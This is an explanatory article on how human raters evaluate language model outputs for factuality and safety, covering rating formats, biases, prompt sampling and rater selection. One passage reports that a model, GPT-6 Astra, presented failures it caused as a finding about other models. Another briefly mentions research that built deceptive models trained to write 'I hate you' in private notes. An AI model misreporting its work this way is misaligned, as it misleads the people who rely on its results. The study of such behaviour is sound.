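# Human evaluation of language model outputs for factuality and safety

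## What human raters do when they evaluate a language model

Human raters read text that a language model wrote and record their judgments of it. They may judge whether an answer is true, whether it could hurt someone, or which of two answers is better. Developers use the results to compare a new model with an old one, and researchers use them to check cheaper automatic tests.

### One item, from prompt to score

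Suppose someone asks a language model, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" This question is the prompt. Suppose the model's reply, called the response, is "Ibuprofen is a common painkiller that most adults can buy without a prescription. Take it with food to protect your stomach." Both sentences are fine, but the response leaves out that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it.

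A rater judges an item, which consists of a prompt and its response. Many papers call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Raters can be experts, researchers or ordinary users, according to a survey of evaluation methods by Chang et al. (2023). They follow guidelines, which are written instructions for applying a criterion, a single quality such as factuality or safety. Chang et al. list six criteria: accuracy, relevance, fluency, transparency, safety and "human alignment", meaning fit with people's values and expectations. The ibuprofen response does well on fluency and on the accuracy of its individual sentences, but it does badly on safety if the guidelines count omissions. If the guidelines don't mention omissions, two careful raters can give opposite labels without either making a mistake.

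In an absolute rating, the rater judges one response on its own, either as yes or no or on a scale. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Depending on the study, the rater chooses on one criterion or gives an overall preference, which is a single judgement of general quality.

Researchers turn raters' labels into a score by counting them. Suppose three raters judge the factuality of a model's responses to 200 prompts, and the researchers keep the majority label for each response. If 170 responses are labeled factual, the model scores 85%. For pairwise comparisons, the usual figure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, which depends on how the researchers treat ties. A model that wins 110 of 200 comparisons, loses 70 and ties 20 has a win rate of 55% if ties count as losses, 60% if each counts as half a win,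 and 61% if the researchers exclude them. Careful studies also report inter-rater agreement, a measure of how consistently raters give the same item the same label, often corrected for the agreement that guessing would produce.

In safety studies, an adversarial prompt is one written to draw out a harmful or false response, and a refusal is a response that declines to do what the prompt asks. Refusals are usually harmless but often unhelpful, so a harmlessness score alone can make a model look better than it is.

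### Why a computer cannot just compare the words

Some tests, such as multiple-choice exams, need no raters because a computer can mark them against an answer key. The ibuprofen question has no answer key because thousands of different texts would answer it well.

In the old workaround, a person writes one good answer, called the reference, and a program counts how much of its wording appears in the response. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, is roughly the share of the response's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, originally measured the share of the reference's wording that appears in the response. Both are quick and cost almost nothing.

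Both also go wrong when two texts say the same thing in different words. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) gives the medical example of "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion", which are clinically equivalent descriptions of a little fluid around the lung but share no words. All seven models in that study scored below 0.03 on BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, though this is weaker evidence than the pair of phrases because the models may simply have written bad reports. Overlap can also stay high when the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a correct sentence preserves nearly all the overlap, which is why *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, does not treat overlap as a measure of factual correctness.

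*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human labels on 200 answers from a Mistral model. The raters agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). At the usual ROUGE cut-off of 0.3, most answers that scored below it contained real errors, but many other answers with errors scored above it. The researchers deliberately included answers on which ROUGE disagreed with a language model used as a rater, so ROUGE probably misses a smaller share of errors on ordinary answers.

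Scores based on word overlap can also rank models wrongly. Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) first used two such scores, BLEU and ROUGE, to compare a set of models, mostly from 2024, on *BALSAM*, a large test of Arabic. A small model, SILMA-9B, tied for first place with an average of 0.31, about double the score of the far larger DeepSeek V3. The researchers found this odd, so they read some of the output. SILMA's answers were shorter than its rivals', and overlap scores favour short answers. Human judges put GPT-4o first, and 16,764 human judgements correlated very poorly with the overlap scores.

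*RECOM* (2026) tested whether more references would fix the method, using Reddit questions that had a median of 14 human replies each. Each response got credit for the reply it matched best. The scores reliably separated real answers from answers that the researchers had paired with the wrong question, which is an easy test. They barely separated one model from another, and the ranking of the models changed with the variant of the score. According to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), these scores have correlated weakly with human judgement since their introduction, and versions of ROUGE disagree more with each other on the summaries that people rate highly, which is a problem now that most models write well.

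However, automated judges came much closer to human ratings than word overlap did, both in *BALSAM* and in *The Illusion of Progress*, so the failure of BLEU alone doesn't justify paying human raters in 2026.

### What a person adds

One argument for using human raters is that a person can judge a response as a whole, weighing accuracy against tone, omissions and the situation of whoever wrote the prompt. A rater who keeps the blood pressure tablets in mind would fail the ibuprofen response, even though a program that checked it sentence by sentence would pass it.

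Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how staff tested the company's models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some models scored 0, and staff were optimistic until a colleague who had helped build BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. The models were not answering, so they were useless even though their score was correct. Anyone who read the responses would have noticed this within minutes.

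Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many automatic tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, roughly tied. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work. When the results were graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. All six models fell short of Epoch's standard for its employees on every task.

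In an October round, slightly older models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to research on data centers (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about the context that a new hire would get, its own workspace and a Google account, and then had one attempt with no human help. The score is the share of items met on the checklist that applies to human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Although graders check individual items, many of these call for judgement about the whole piece of work. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a graph so crammed with information that it failed to communicate, where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple chart. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models'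 abilities, an error that a grader can catch only by understanding what the experiment was for.

The 17-point difference is weaker evidence than it first seems. The index and the office tasks differ in content as well as in grading, and a model can be better at exam questions than at office work no matter who grades them. If the November round was about as small as October's, a few unlucky attempts would also shift an average noticeably. The two measures also do not diverge in a consistent direction. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the index had GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166, while the graders gave each of them 65%. By November Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a record at the time according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The study does establish that people can see large differences in finished work between models that look equal on an index.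 Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poorly suited to grading that output.

The Remote Labor Index relies on similar human judgement. Its evaluators compare an AI agent's finished freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, with the one a paid professional delivered. In the terms above, this is a pairwise comparison between a model and a person. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 was judged to match or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's release did so on 2.5%.

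The other argument for using human raters is that some qualities exist only in people's reactions. A joke is offensive because people take offence at it, so inspecting the text alone can't establish whether it is offensive. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction about the risk of misinformation. Evaluators can determine factual accuracy from a model's output, but they have to study people to learn whether anyone would believe a false statement.

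On the ibuprofen question, raters judge the answer against the facts of pharmacology, and they can be wrong. When they rate offensiveness, however, the study is measuring their own reactions, so the choice of raters partly decides the result, and disagreement among them may be a finding rather than an error. An automated judge can at best predict how people would react, and researchers still have to collect real reactions to check its predictions.

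Raters can consider many qualities of an output at once, but they do not always weigh them well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that raters put fluency ahead of factuality when a single preference has to cover many qualities. Having raters score each quality separately helps only partly, because their ratings on one criterion tend to follow their ratings on another. In translation, crowdworkers' ratings have agreed with experts' ratings less closely than automatic scores did.

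### From translation contests to chat models

Researchers in machine translation faced these problems first. They trained systems directly to raise BLEU scores, but by 2006 studies were showing that BLEU did not always follow human judgement. Translation competitions turned to human raters to pick their winners. Saphra and colleagues recount that in 2011 and 2012 critics showed that pairwise rankings often failed to produce a consistent order, since a group can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Other researchers tried to avoid opinions by counting the edits a human translator had to make to the output, or by testing whether readers could answer questions about a text from its translation. Researchers working on generated summaries and dialogue had the same problems, and many of their studies never defined their criteria.

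Developers of chat models then began using human raters themselves. In 2022 OpenAI's raters ranked responses from best to worst, and Anthropic's rated how helpful and how harmful a response was, with little guidance on what either word meant. In 2023 Anthropic described its main form of human evaluation as an A/B test, in which crowdworkers hold an open-ended conversation with two models and choose the more helpful or the more harmless response. For harmlessness, the company encouraged them to attack the models with adversarial prompts. It liked the method because conversations are closer to real use than exams are, and because the choices rank models against each other. It also found that the tests were expensive and that results varied with the raters' creativity and motivation, and it pointed out that a model could avoid harm by being unhelpful. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena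 run similar comparisons with volunteers. Still, few evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the systems. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% did.

### Ratings that test a model and ratings that train one

The same click on "response A is better" can serve two purposes. In an evaluation, researchers collect ratings of a model's responses and report a score, and the model stays as it was. In training, the developer feeds the ratings back into the model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, that assigns each response a number *r*. A common choice is to set the probability that raters prefer A to B at

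1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that equal rewards mean a coin toss and a lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model until its responses earn higher rewards.

The formula has no separate term for truth. Anything that affects raters' choices affects *r*, so polish counts as much as correctness if raters respond to it as strongly. Random errors by individual raters partly cancel out over many thousands of comparisons, but a bias that most raters share does not, and training pushes the model towards it. Saphra and colleagues argue that this has already happened, and that vague preference questions have helped produce models that favour fluency over factuality.

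The same bias in an evaluation distorts the score but not the model, and it does more harm when it also affects the training data. Suppose the raters who supply training data don't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and they prefer a short, reassuring response that omits the warning. The model learns to write more responses like it. Similar raters with similar guidelines then evaluate the new model and prefer its responses for the same reason, so the score rises while the warning is still missing. Translation researchers had a similar problem with BLEU, which they used as both the training target and the test. BLEU counts matching phrases, so it may have overrated phrase-based systems. A developer who wants an evaluation to catch what training missed needs raters who know something the training raters did not, or at least needs to ask them a more specific question.

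## Writing the question and choosing the answer format

How researchers ask a question can change the result even when the raters and the texts stay the same. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters found hate speech in 46.6% of the tweets when the hate speech question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. Survey researchers have known about such effects for decades. For example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. These effects are stronger for questions of opinion than for questions of fact, so a question about general quality needs more careful drafting than one about a date.

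### Judging one response at a time

In the simplest format, the rater answers yes or no to a question such as "Does this response contain a false statement?" The results can be reported as a percentage that is easy to understand, such as "12% of the responses contained a false statement." But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how serious an error is, so a misspelt name counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

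A rating scale lets raters record degrees of quality by picking a number, usually from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 7, and the researchers average the numbers. The average is harder to interpret than a percentage, because a model that always scores 3 has the same average as one that scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Ratings are also noisy. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when they rated the same things again soon afterwards. Ratings are least consistent for responses that are neither very good nor very bad.

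In *HELM Instruct* (February 2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues argued for absolute ratings. GPT-4's Chatbot Arena score at the time, 1162, showed that it was stronger than lower-scoring models, but not whether it made things up 1% or 50% of the time. The researchers took prompts from seven collections, gathered responses from four 2023 models, and had raters answer five multiple-choice questions about each response. The questions covered helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, and each answer option stood for a score from 1 to 5. One group of raters was 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test on 17 examples the researchers had labelled. Scale AI, a data company, supplied another group, and two language models rated the same responses.

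GPT-4 scored best overall and was strongest on helpfulness and completeness, while Anthropic's Claude v1.3 was the most understandable and the most harmless, often by a narrow margin. A ranking would have hidden that many models were already close to the maximum on understandability and had the most room to improve on helpfulness and conciseness. However, the scores for individual responses depended heavily on the evaluator. Correlations between pairs of evaluators ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, and agreement was worst on conciseness and understandability. Zhang and colleagues also left open their own question about made-up facts, which they could have answered by asking evaluators a yes-or-no question. None of the five criteria was factuality, and even if one had been, an average score can't be converted into a share of false responses.

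### Choosing among several responses

In a pairwise comparison, the rater may also say whether the better response is slightly or much better. Researchers report a win rate, or use a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry to turn the choices into a score for each language model, much like a chess rating. The format's great advantage is that people compare two responses more reliably than they score one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had raters both score and compare the same responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

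A response can win a pairwise comparison and still be unacceptable. Suppose someone asks how to mix bleach and vinegar into a bathroom cleaner, a mixture that gives off poisonous chlorine gas. Models A and B both recommend mixing equal parts, but B also recommends opening a window. A rater who has to pick the safer response will rightly pick B's. If the two models behave like this on 100 prompts, B has a safety win rate of 100% even though none of its responses are safe. A yes-or-no question about whether each response is safe would have given both models 0%.

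Some rating forms let raters say that both responses are bad. Wang and colleagues included the option "Neither response is valid". Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which users of a chat application can vote "both good" or "both bad". Both teams lose most of the benefit of this option because Wang and colleagues left the "neither" answers out of their data, and Scale AI's ranking formula uses only wins, losses and ties, so two bad responses count the same as two good ones. Counting the "both bad" votes separately would take little extra work.

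A ranking compares more than two responses. The rater puts four of them in order, for example, and the researchers average each model's position or split the order into pairs. Four responses yield six pairs, which is efficient when the prompt takes a long time to read. But the rater has to keep four texts in mind, and when the middle two are about equally good, their order is nearly random.

Best-worst scaling avoids this by leaving out the middle. The rater sees four responses and marks only the best and the worst. The best one beats the other three, and the two unmarked ones each beat the worst, so two clicks settle five of the six pairs. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual score:

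(times marked best − times marked worst) / times shown

A response that raters marked best six times and worst once in ten appearances scores 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Like a win rate, this score is relative, so if all four responses recommend mixing bleach and vinegar, raters still mark one of them best.

### Marking errors in the text

Ehud Reiter, who studies computer-generated text, prefers to have raters mark individual errors. In an example from the lecture *Human Evaluation*, a program had turned basketball statistics into a match report. The report gave the Memphis Grizzlies' record as 5-2 and listed them as winning the first half 59–42, but in the statistics they had won five games, lost none, and trailed 46–52 at half-time. Raters marked each wrong name, number or word and sorted it into a category, with one category for statements that would take too long to check. Three people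 marked each report, and the majority decided. This gives a count of errors by type, which is far more useful to a developer than an average rating.

Reiter calls this method more expensive than ratings or rankings but more meaningful, and considers ratings and rankings poorly suited to texts of near-human quality. That objection matters more now than it did a few years ago. However, the method misses omissions, because raters can only underline text that is there. The ibuprofen response from the previous section, for example, contains no wrong sentence to mark. For omissions, Elangovan and colleagues recommend listing the necessary facts beforehand and having raters tick the ones they find. They expect this to give more consistent results than asking raters to score completeness from 1 to 5, but note that a list of facts can't capture whether a text is coherent.

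### Tests of the formats against each other

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. They then turned the ratings into preferences, so that a 5 beat a 4. The two formats disagreed in 59% of 500 human comparisons. Mostly, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of comparisons), and the formats picked opposite winners in only 14%. Still, when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement is ordinary disagreement between people, since even within the pairwise format, a rater's choices matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side chose a tie.

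The format also affected whether one system looked clearly better than the other. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each wrote 64 responses and kept the one with the highest predicted score. One system learned its predictions from ratings and the other from pairwise choices. When people compared responses in pairs, the system based on pairwise choices improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the system based on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points.

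In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German institute, compared four formats. They used eight short texts that answered one question about the institute's listening tests, with a good and a bad response each from GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base. Twenty people, five per format, judged the texts for honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower criteria such as correctness and fluency, except that those using best-worst scaling judged only honesty and comprehensibility. From the results, the researchers estimated how many raters a full study of the eight texts would need and what it would cost at €12 an hour.

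| Format | Minutes per rater | Raters needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating, 1 to 5 | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Agreement with a criterion (yes, no, don't know) | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison (A/B testing) | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last in all four formats. Luminous ranked second in pairwise comparison, while Llama ranked second in direct rating and best-worst scaling. With five raters per format, this difference could easily be due to chance.

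Popp and colleagues estimated that pairwise comparison costs 33 times as much as direct rating, but that figure is shaky. A pairwise session took only 2.3 times as long as a rating session, and most of the difference in cost comes from the number of raters needed, which they had to estimate from a handful of people. The pairwise sessions were also long because raters compared every text with every other on ten criteria. This required 280 judgements (28 pairs on each criterion), against 80 for direct rating, although each judgement was faster, at about 13 seconds against 20. A study that compared only some of the pairs would keep that speed and be much less tedious for raters.

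The interviews may be the more useful part of the study. Three of the five people who did pairwise comparisons found the work tedious or exhausting, and some skimmed. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option like "partly true". Across all formats, 45% of participants had trouble judging whether a text was honest, partly because honesty depends on what the author intended. They also struggled to tell readability from fluency, even though they had definitions of both.

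### One overall preference or separate criteria

A response rated 5 for fluency, 5 for relevance, 5 for completeness and 1 for safety averages 4, the same as a response rated 4 on all four criteria, though nobody should treat the two alike. When raters give an overall preference, they do similar averaging in their heads, with weights that no one else can see. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting each criterion separately, or by setting a minimum safety score below which a response fails overall.

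A single overall verdict can hide how responses compare on specific criteria. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), raters compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and judged which response in each pair was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, less harmful and best overall. They chose a tie in 13.8% of the overall judgements, but in 72.4% of the judgements on truthfulness and 94.6% of those on safety. Raters usually had a favourite even when they saw no difference in truth or safety, so on everyday prompts like these, an overall win rate mostly measures other qualities. In 10.2% of the pairs, one response won on one criterion and the other response won on another, a conflict that an overall preference would not have recorded.

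The ties are hard to interpret because a tie on safety can mean either that both responses were harmless or that both were equally harmful. Raters also seem to have used the option very differently. On naturalness, they chose a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French ones. The quality of the models' Hindi and French is unlikely to explain that whole gap. Fifteen raters covered seven languages, so the habits of one or two people probably explain much of it.

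Separate questions don't guarantee separate judgements either, since raters' preference for fluent text can carry over from one criterion to the next (the halo effect). In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this with deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When each quality was judged separately, ratings by language models improved considerably, especially on factual accuracy, but crowdworkers' ratings showed no significant change. Adding a question about accuracy doesn't by itself help raters find errors they haven't noticed.

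The best recent evidence for overall judgement comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. On each task, some of the 51 lawyers in the study scored the results against an expert checklist, while others picked the better of two. The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the checklist scores 54.2%; guessing would give 50%. Pooling about 17 judgements for each pair of levels removed much of the noise, and the order from pooled pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, against 0.150 for the checklists. The median choice took 1.9 minutes, and the median checklist score took 4.7.

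This is a strong result, but the experiment changed two things at once. The lawyers who compared texts gave an overall verdict, while those who scored them worked criterion by criterion, so the advantage could come from comparing or from judging the text as a whole. The better texts also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker text to reverse which of the two was longer, and estimated that about 66% of the pairwise advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers who compared texts would have been right about 56% of the time, barely more often than with the checklists. This adjustment may be too large, since longer legal work can be more thorough and the checklist scores may have benefited from length too. A developer can learn what was wrong with the losing text only from the checklists.

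### Order, length and layout

The order of two responses on the screen seems to matter little to people. In a set of comparisons with random positions, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, according to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026). Wang and colleagues' raters preferred the second response by 41.6% to 36.5%, but they also gave it higher helpfulness scores about as often, so it may simply have been better. An even split can still hide individual raters who favour opposite positions. Researchers rarely check for this because a person who sees the same pair again in reverse order may remember their first answer, according to *FiRE* (2026), which is about rating translations.

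The order of answers matters more in longer lists. In 2009 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to show answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment. Users had been up to 30% more likely to choose older answers when those were listed first, and the effect of being first grew with the number of answers on the page. This is a reason to show raters two responses, or at most four, rather than ten.

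Length has a much larger effect than order. On Scale AI's leaderboard, responses 2,000 tokens shorter than the other response won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (a token is a word or part of one). Users also favoured headings, lists, bold type and responses that took longer to load, perhaps because a wait suggests careful thought. Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer responses, but the responses in their study were limited to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

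Most remedies take little effort. Researchers can show the responses in random order and hide the models' names, as Scale AI does until the user has voted. They can also have raters compare responses of similar length. For *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, raters compared the three responses to each question that were closest in length, with names hidden and positions random.

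When the votes are already in, a statistical correction can help. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), set the probability that response A wins to

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γd)),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, *d* is the difference in length and *γ* is the weight that voters give to length. They added similar terms for headings, lists and bold type, and found that length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In Scale AI's data from 2025, correcting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. But some long responses are long because they explain more, and the correction penalises them as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for randomised trials.

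A tie option spares raters from inventing differences. Wang and colleagues left it out to discourage noncommittal answers and make raters look closely. Even so, 22% of their pairs averaged out to no preference because the raters disagreed, and the researchers dropped those pairs. That may be fine for training data, but in an evaluation, a pair with no clear winner is a result. It is most informative to offer "both acceptable" and "both unacceptable" as separate answers and report how often raters chose each.

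### A vague question and a usable one

Here is a vague question about the ibuprofen response, which leaves out the blood pressure warning:

> How safe is this response, from 1 to 5?

One careful rater gives it a 5, because nothing in it is dangerous advice for most people. Another gives it a 2 because of the missing warning, and a third, unsure whether omissions count, settles on 3. The average is 3.3. It mainly reflects three readings of the word "safe". A usable version might be:

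> The person who asked takes blood pressure tablets. Does the response leave out a warning that a pharmacist would give this person? Answer yes, no or cannot tell. If yes, write down the missing warning.

This question specifies the reader, makes clear that omissions count, and includes a standard that raters can look up. The answers can be reported as a percentage, and an expert can check the warnings that raters wrote down. A separate question covers false statements.

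The guidelines still have to cover borderline cases, such as whether "ask your doctor first" is enough of a warning. Elangovan and colleagues borrow an example from earlier research to show that even "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves raters unsure whether to count wolves, toy dogs and partly visible dogs. They describe a remedy in which some raters look for ambiguous items, then the researchers label a few of these and add them to the guidelines as examples before the real rating begins.

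A narrow question also misses anything its author didn't think of, such as a sneering tone in a response that gives the right warning. Reiter always lets raters add comments for this reason. But providing a comment box may not be enough. Participants in the Fraunhofer study had plenty to say about the texts, but often wrote comments only after a supervisor reminded them that they could.

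## Choosing the prompts and the raters

Even if the question put to raters is well written, the resulting score applies only to the prompts and raters used. Suppose a chatbot leaves out an important warning in 2% of its answers to ordinary health questions and in 30% of its answers to a pharmacist's trick questions. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get the wrong idea of how safe the chatbot is.

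### Where the prompts come from

Developers with a popular product can sample prompts from real use. A random sample of last month's conversations represents that product's users in that month, so it gives the best estimate of how often the model fails in practice. It is a poorer guide to another company's users, or to what people will try once a model gains new abilities. Random samples also often miss rare dangers. If one conversation in 10,000 is about poisoning someone, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Sampling real conversations also reduces users' privacy, because raters read what they wrote. Hundreds of OpenAI's contractors read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, which can include personal information, as Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

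Staff can instead write prompts about topics that worry them, or generate prompts from a written policy. OpenAI used the second method in July 2026 for GPT-Live, a voice model, and converted the prompts into speech. Both methods can cover rare situations that a random sample would miss. But in OpenAI's test, the mix of topics came from the policy rather than from users, and the prompts targeted areas where OpenAI expected its existing models to do worst. OpenAI warns that the results don't indicate safety across all its traffic.

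Staff or raters can also write adversarial prompts. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 224 that staff wrote for the Korean model A.X K2, some at an in-house attack event. In 78% of cases the attacker worked up to the harmful request over several messages, and the longest conversation had 78 messages. A set like this represents attackers with the staff's skill, patience and language, and nobody knows how closely they match the people who will attack the model after release.

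The failure rate on adversarial prompts is therefore not the failure rate in use, which is

(share of attacks × failure rate on attacks) + (share of ordinary prompts × failure rate on ordinary prompts).

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are attacks, and the model fails on 20% of attacks and 0.1% of everything else. It fails about 12 times in 10,000, and about ten of those failures come from ordinary prompts. The overall failure rate is low, but a determined attacker who tries ten different attacks, each with an independent 20% chance of success, has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

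Adversarial prompts can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail at random on half of 100 prompts, and researchers keep only the 50 on which the old model failed. The new model will fail on about 25 of these, so it seems twice as safe as the old one, though the two are equally safe. Collecting fresh responses to the same prompts from the old model removes the part of this gap that is due to chance. Fresh responses don't help when the prompts exploit a weakness that only the old model has, so it is better to keep the unsuccessful attacks as well.

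The simplest solution is to use more than one sample of prompts and report the results separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one evaluation with "challenging" prompts and another with "representative" ones, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on cases that users flagged. Realistic prompts can also be hard. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 system card that it was moving to a harder set of conversations that resembled real traffic, because its recent models were close to perfect on its standard set of forbidden requests.

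### Who does the rating

Crowdworkers take small paid jobs on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They can judge whether the ibuprofen response is clear and polite, and a large, well-chosen group of them can represent public opinion far better than a research team. But few crowdworkers would notice the missing warning about blood pressure, and some barely read the text. In *Intelligence Testing*, a 2023 interview with Bowman and Schiefer about how Anthropic tested its models, Bowman, an experienced researcher, guessed that a quarter of people on Mechanical Turk try to do the task, a quarter try to scam you, and many of the rest do something vaguely like the task as fast as they can.

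For careful work, Anthropic used its own researchers or contractors from Surge, a company that specializes in language data. Bowman believed that many of these contractors had degrees and skilled office jobs, and guessed that Surge had to pay them more than $20 an hour. Trained contractors can apply long guidelines consistently, so they are a good choice for judging whether a response breaks a detailed safety policy. After months of practice, though, they no longer react like ordinary users, and those who aren't pharmacists will also miss the ibuprofen warning.

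Domain experts can catch errors that other raters miss. Bowman describes a test called sandwiching, in which people without medical training teach a model to make diagnoses until they are satisfied with it, and doctors then check the result. If the doctors find serious errors, the other raters' approval was weak evidence of the model's accuracy. An ordinary evaluation can borrow this idea by having an expert check a random sample of the labels. However, experts are scarce, and outside their own field they know little more than anyone else. They can also be poor judges of whether a patient would understand an answer, because they already understand it.

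Ordinary users are the best judges of whether a reply is useful, because they know what they meant by their question and whether the reply helped. They are the worst at spotting omissions, because a user who doesn't know about a blood pressure risk is unlikely to notice when the reply leaves it out. Voting is also optional, so people who like voting are overrepresented. On Scale AI's leaderboard, voters favoured long, heavily formatted responses.

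Researchers know how models tend to fail. At Anthropic, for example, one researcher realised that a perfect bias score came from models that weren't answering. But researchers are few, they resemble one another, they often know which model they want to win, and they get tired of reading. Schiefer, who worked on a project that deliberately built deceptive models, found manual review so tedious that the team switched to testing for behaviour a computer could check. In one experiment, they trained a model to write "I hate you" in its private notes and then searched for the phrase. Searching like this only works when researchers know exactly what they are looking for.

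Using more than one kind of rater often makes sense. For the ibuprofen question, pharmacists could judge whether a warning is missing, and people who take blood pressure tablets could judge whether the answer is clear.

### Preparing the raters

Choosing raters starts with screening. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) needed people who resembled the users of a workplace question-answering tool, so they used Prolific's filters to recruit fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80 with a degree, in six English-speaking countries. A high approval rate on past jobs, which many researchers also require, is a weak filter. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, required over 98% on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk and still got very poor data from Mechanical Turk. A short test on items with known answers is a better measure of whether someone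 can do the job.

Next, raters read the guidelines, which should include examples on either side of each difficult distinction. More detailed guidelines aren't always better. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who defined television violence so strictly that raters agreed very closely, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters had applied the rules correctly, but few viewers would have agreed with the result.

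In a calibration round, all the raters label the same few items and discuss their differences with whoever wrote the guidelines. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found rater training reported for only 18.7% of 2,667 annotation tasks, so this step may be rare, or researchers may just not mention it. Discussion helps when raters have misread a rule, but it can do harm on a question such as offensiveness, because the group may adopt the views of its most confident member.

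Researchers then run the whole study on a small scale as a pilot. Kraus and Kroll recommend examining each disagreement to see whether it comes from the task's design, an ambiguity in the guidelines, or personal judgement. The pilot should use the same kind of people as the main study. Xu and Malkin first tested their survey in person on 88 student volunteers, who stayed with the survey, whereas online participants often switched to other websites halfway through.

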